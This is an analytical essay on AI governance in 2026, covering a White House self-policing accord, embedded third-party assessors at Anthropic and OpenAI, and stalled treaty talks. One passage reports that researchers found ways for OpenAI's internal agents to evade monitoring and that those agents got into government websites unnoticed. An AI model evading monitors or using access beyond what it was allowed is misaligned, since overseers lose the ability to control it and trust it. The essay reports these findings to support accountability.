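Eleven days after the suit, Trump and six technology leaders signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the leaders as Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. The leaders promised that each company would have internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to study the auditor's findings.

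Trump called the accord "morally binding", so it has no legal force. Görgen objects that no public authority receives the audits or can punish a company that breaks its promise. House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned "consequences" without naming any. Trump also suggested a committee of about ten people to oversee the industry but did not define its powers.

For now, a company's directors can read a damning audit report and do nothing, and people outside the company may never learn of it. An independent audit is still better than none, and a board that receives such a report will find it harder to claim later that it didn't know about the problems. The accord acknowledges that its steps might eventually become law.

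The accord also makes it harder to describe American policy as a steady government takeover. In June the Commerce Department made a company withdraw its best models, and in September the president praised the industry's "self-policing". In both cases, officials and executives settled the matter between them, and no one else had a right to take part. If a treaty relied on the same people, its enforcement could swing just as quickly between harsh and nonexistent.

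### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors offer a test of accountable transparency, which means that outsiders can see enough to judge an organisation and make it answer for what they find. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, would have much the same access as Anthropic's employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

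In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026).

Outside researchers have found problems with OpenAI's AI agents and with how the company monitors them. Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents and found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR published these gaps in October, and OpenAI now monitors all such training for its most capable models. Transluce had already discovered that OpenAI's agents had got into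 websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Görgen says the company had not noticed.

METR's October review of Anthropic shows how redaction can prevent readers from checking a reviewer's conclusions. METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models going out of control was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Some examples that the public could not see led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. It is encouraging that readers learned this unflattering conclusion, but they had to take METR's word for it.

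Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners who work inside banks. This overstates the assessors' power, because a bank examiner represents a public regulator that can order changes, whereas METR can only publish its findings. Delay could also make those findings less useful. If a company releases a new flagship model every few months, a report that appears two months late may not help in deciding whether to release the model it describes.

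An AI treaty could give assessors the same access and right to publish, but let an independent judge decide on redactions instead of the company. The judge could rule on which details were dangerous or commercially secret, and set a deadline. The treaty would also need to have assessors examine how officials or executives might use an obedient AI against other people. METR's two reports concern AI that might escape its developers' control, and contain little about this other risk.

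### Where negotiations stand

By early December 2026, no government had proposed a binding treaty with limits like those in the MIRI draft. Neither the US–China talks agreed to in September nor the two presidents' November understanding on military AI creates a body to carry out inspections or hear complaints.

The terms a treaty would use are also unsettled. On the day of the White House accord, Trump signed an order that made "super intelligence" the official term for all AI. Görgen reports that it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition to Congress. If American negotiators used the order's broad definition, a treaty limiting superintelligence could apply even to simple AI such as spam filters.

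The United Nations has a wide membership but limited power over the countries that matter most for AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both can inform governments but cannot bind them. The United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026. AI companies asked the UN Security Council for rules in September, but the US and China can each veto its resolutions.

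Britain is trying a smaller forum, the G20 group of large economies, which it will chair in 2027. In September its prime minister, Andy Burnham, presented the country as an honest broker for a global agreement, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported. On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets them out:

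- People can tell when AI is going wrong, and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. It has warned Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations". According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute also sees no reliable proof that these methods will work for more powerful systems.

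The second and third guardrails would clearly improve on the White House accord, because they promise information to the public and checks by outsiders. But the announcement includes no inspectors, penalties or court. All four guardrails are mainly about developers and their AI, and none stops a government from using AI against its own citizens. Burnham wants "elected governments serving the public" to shape the technology, yet the G20 includes China and Saudi Arabia, whose people cannot vote their rulers out.

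American secrecy could also hinder independent testing. Burnham is offering other countries the institute's help in testing models, but Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders do not know whether the White House framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain could sign a compact on independent checks and still have to ask Washington for access to the models.

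### Would a treaty correct this or build on it?

None of the American controls is entrenched. The Commerce Department lifted its restriction on Anthropic after 18 days, OpenAI eventually launched GPT-5.6, and Congress could still change the law. The evidence covers less than a year under one president, so it shows more about how officials act in a hurry than about what they could make permanent.

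The US government cleared trusted partners before it had finished its framework, then refused to disclose the partners or the framework. This supports critics who expect governments to gain powers over AI before protections are in place. Under a treaty, the Commerce Department would probably still license chips, and the NSA might well test models. Signing a treaty with China would not by itself make these agencies publish their rules or answer to a court.

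Supporters of a treaty can reply that all this happened without one. A hospital in Brazil that used Fable 5 would have lost it in June because of one foreign government's decision. Brazil had no vote on that decision and no right to an explanation, and a treaty could give it both. Rivalry with China is also one of the best excuses for secrecy, and that excuse would be weaker if Chinese inspectors had a right to know the threshold for testing a model. But the two governments could share the threshold with each other and keep it from everyone else, much as American and Soviet inspectors reported to their own governments.

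The supporters' argument is more convincing about foreigners, who currently have little say under American law, but the critics are more convincing about what happens inside a country, since most treaty drafts leave domestic enforcement to each government. It therefore matters whether domestic law comes before or after a treaty. Britain plans to seek an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The Center for American Progress wants Congress to act now by requiring the government to disclose any restriction on a model and letting courts review it. If Congress waited until a treaty was in force, officials could refuse to disclose restrictions by arguing that this would break a promise to China.
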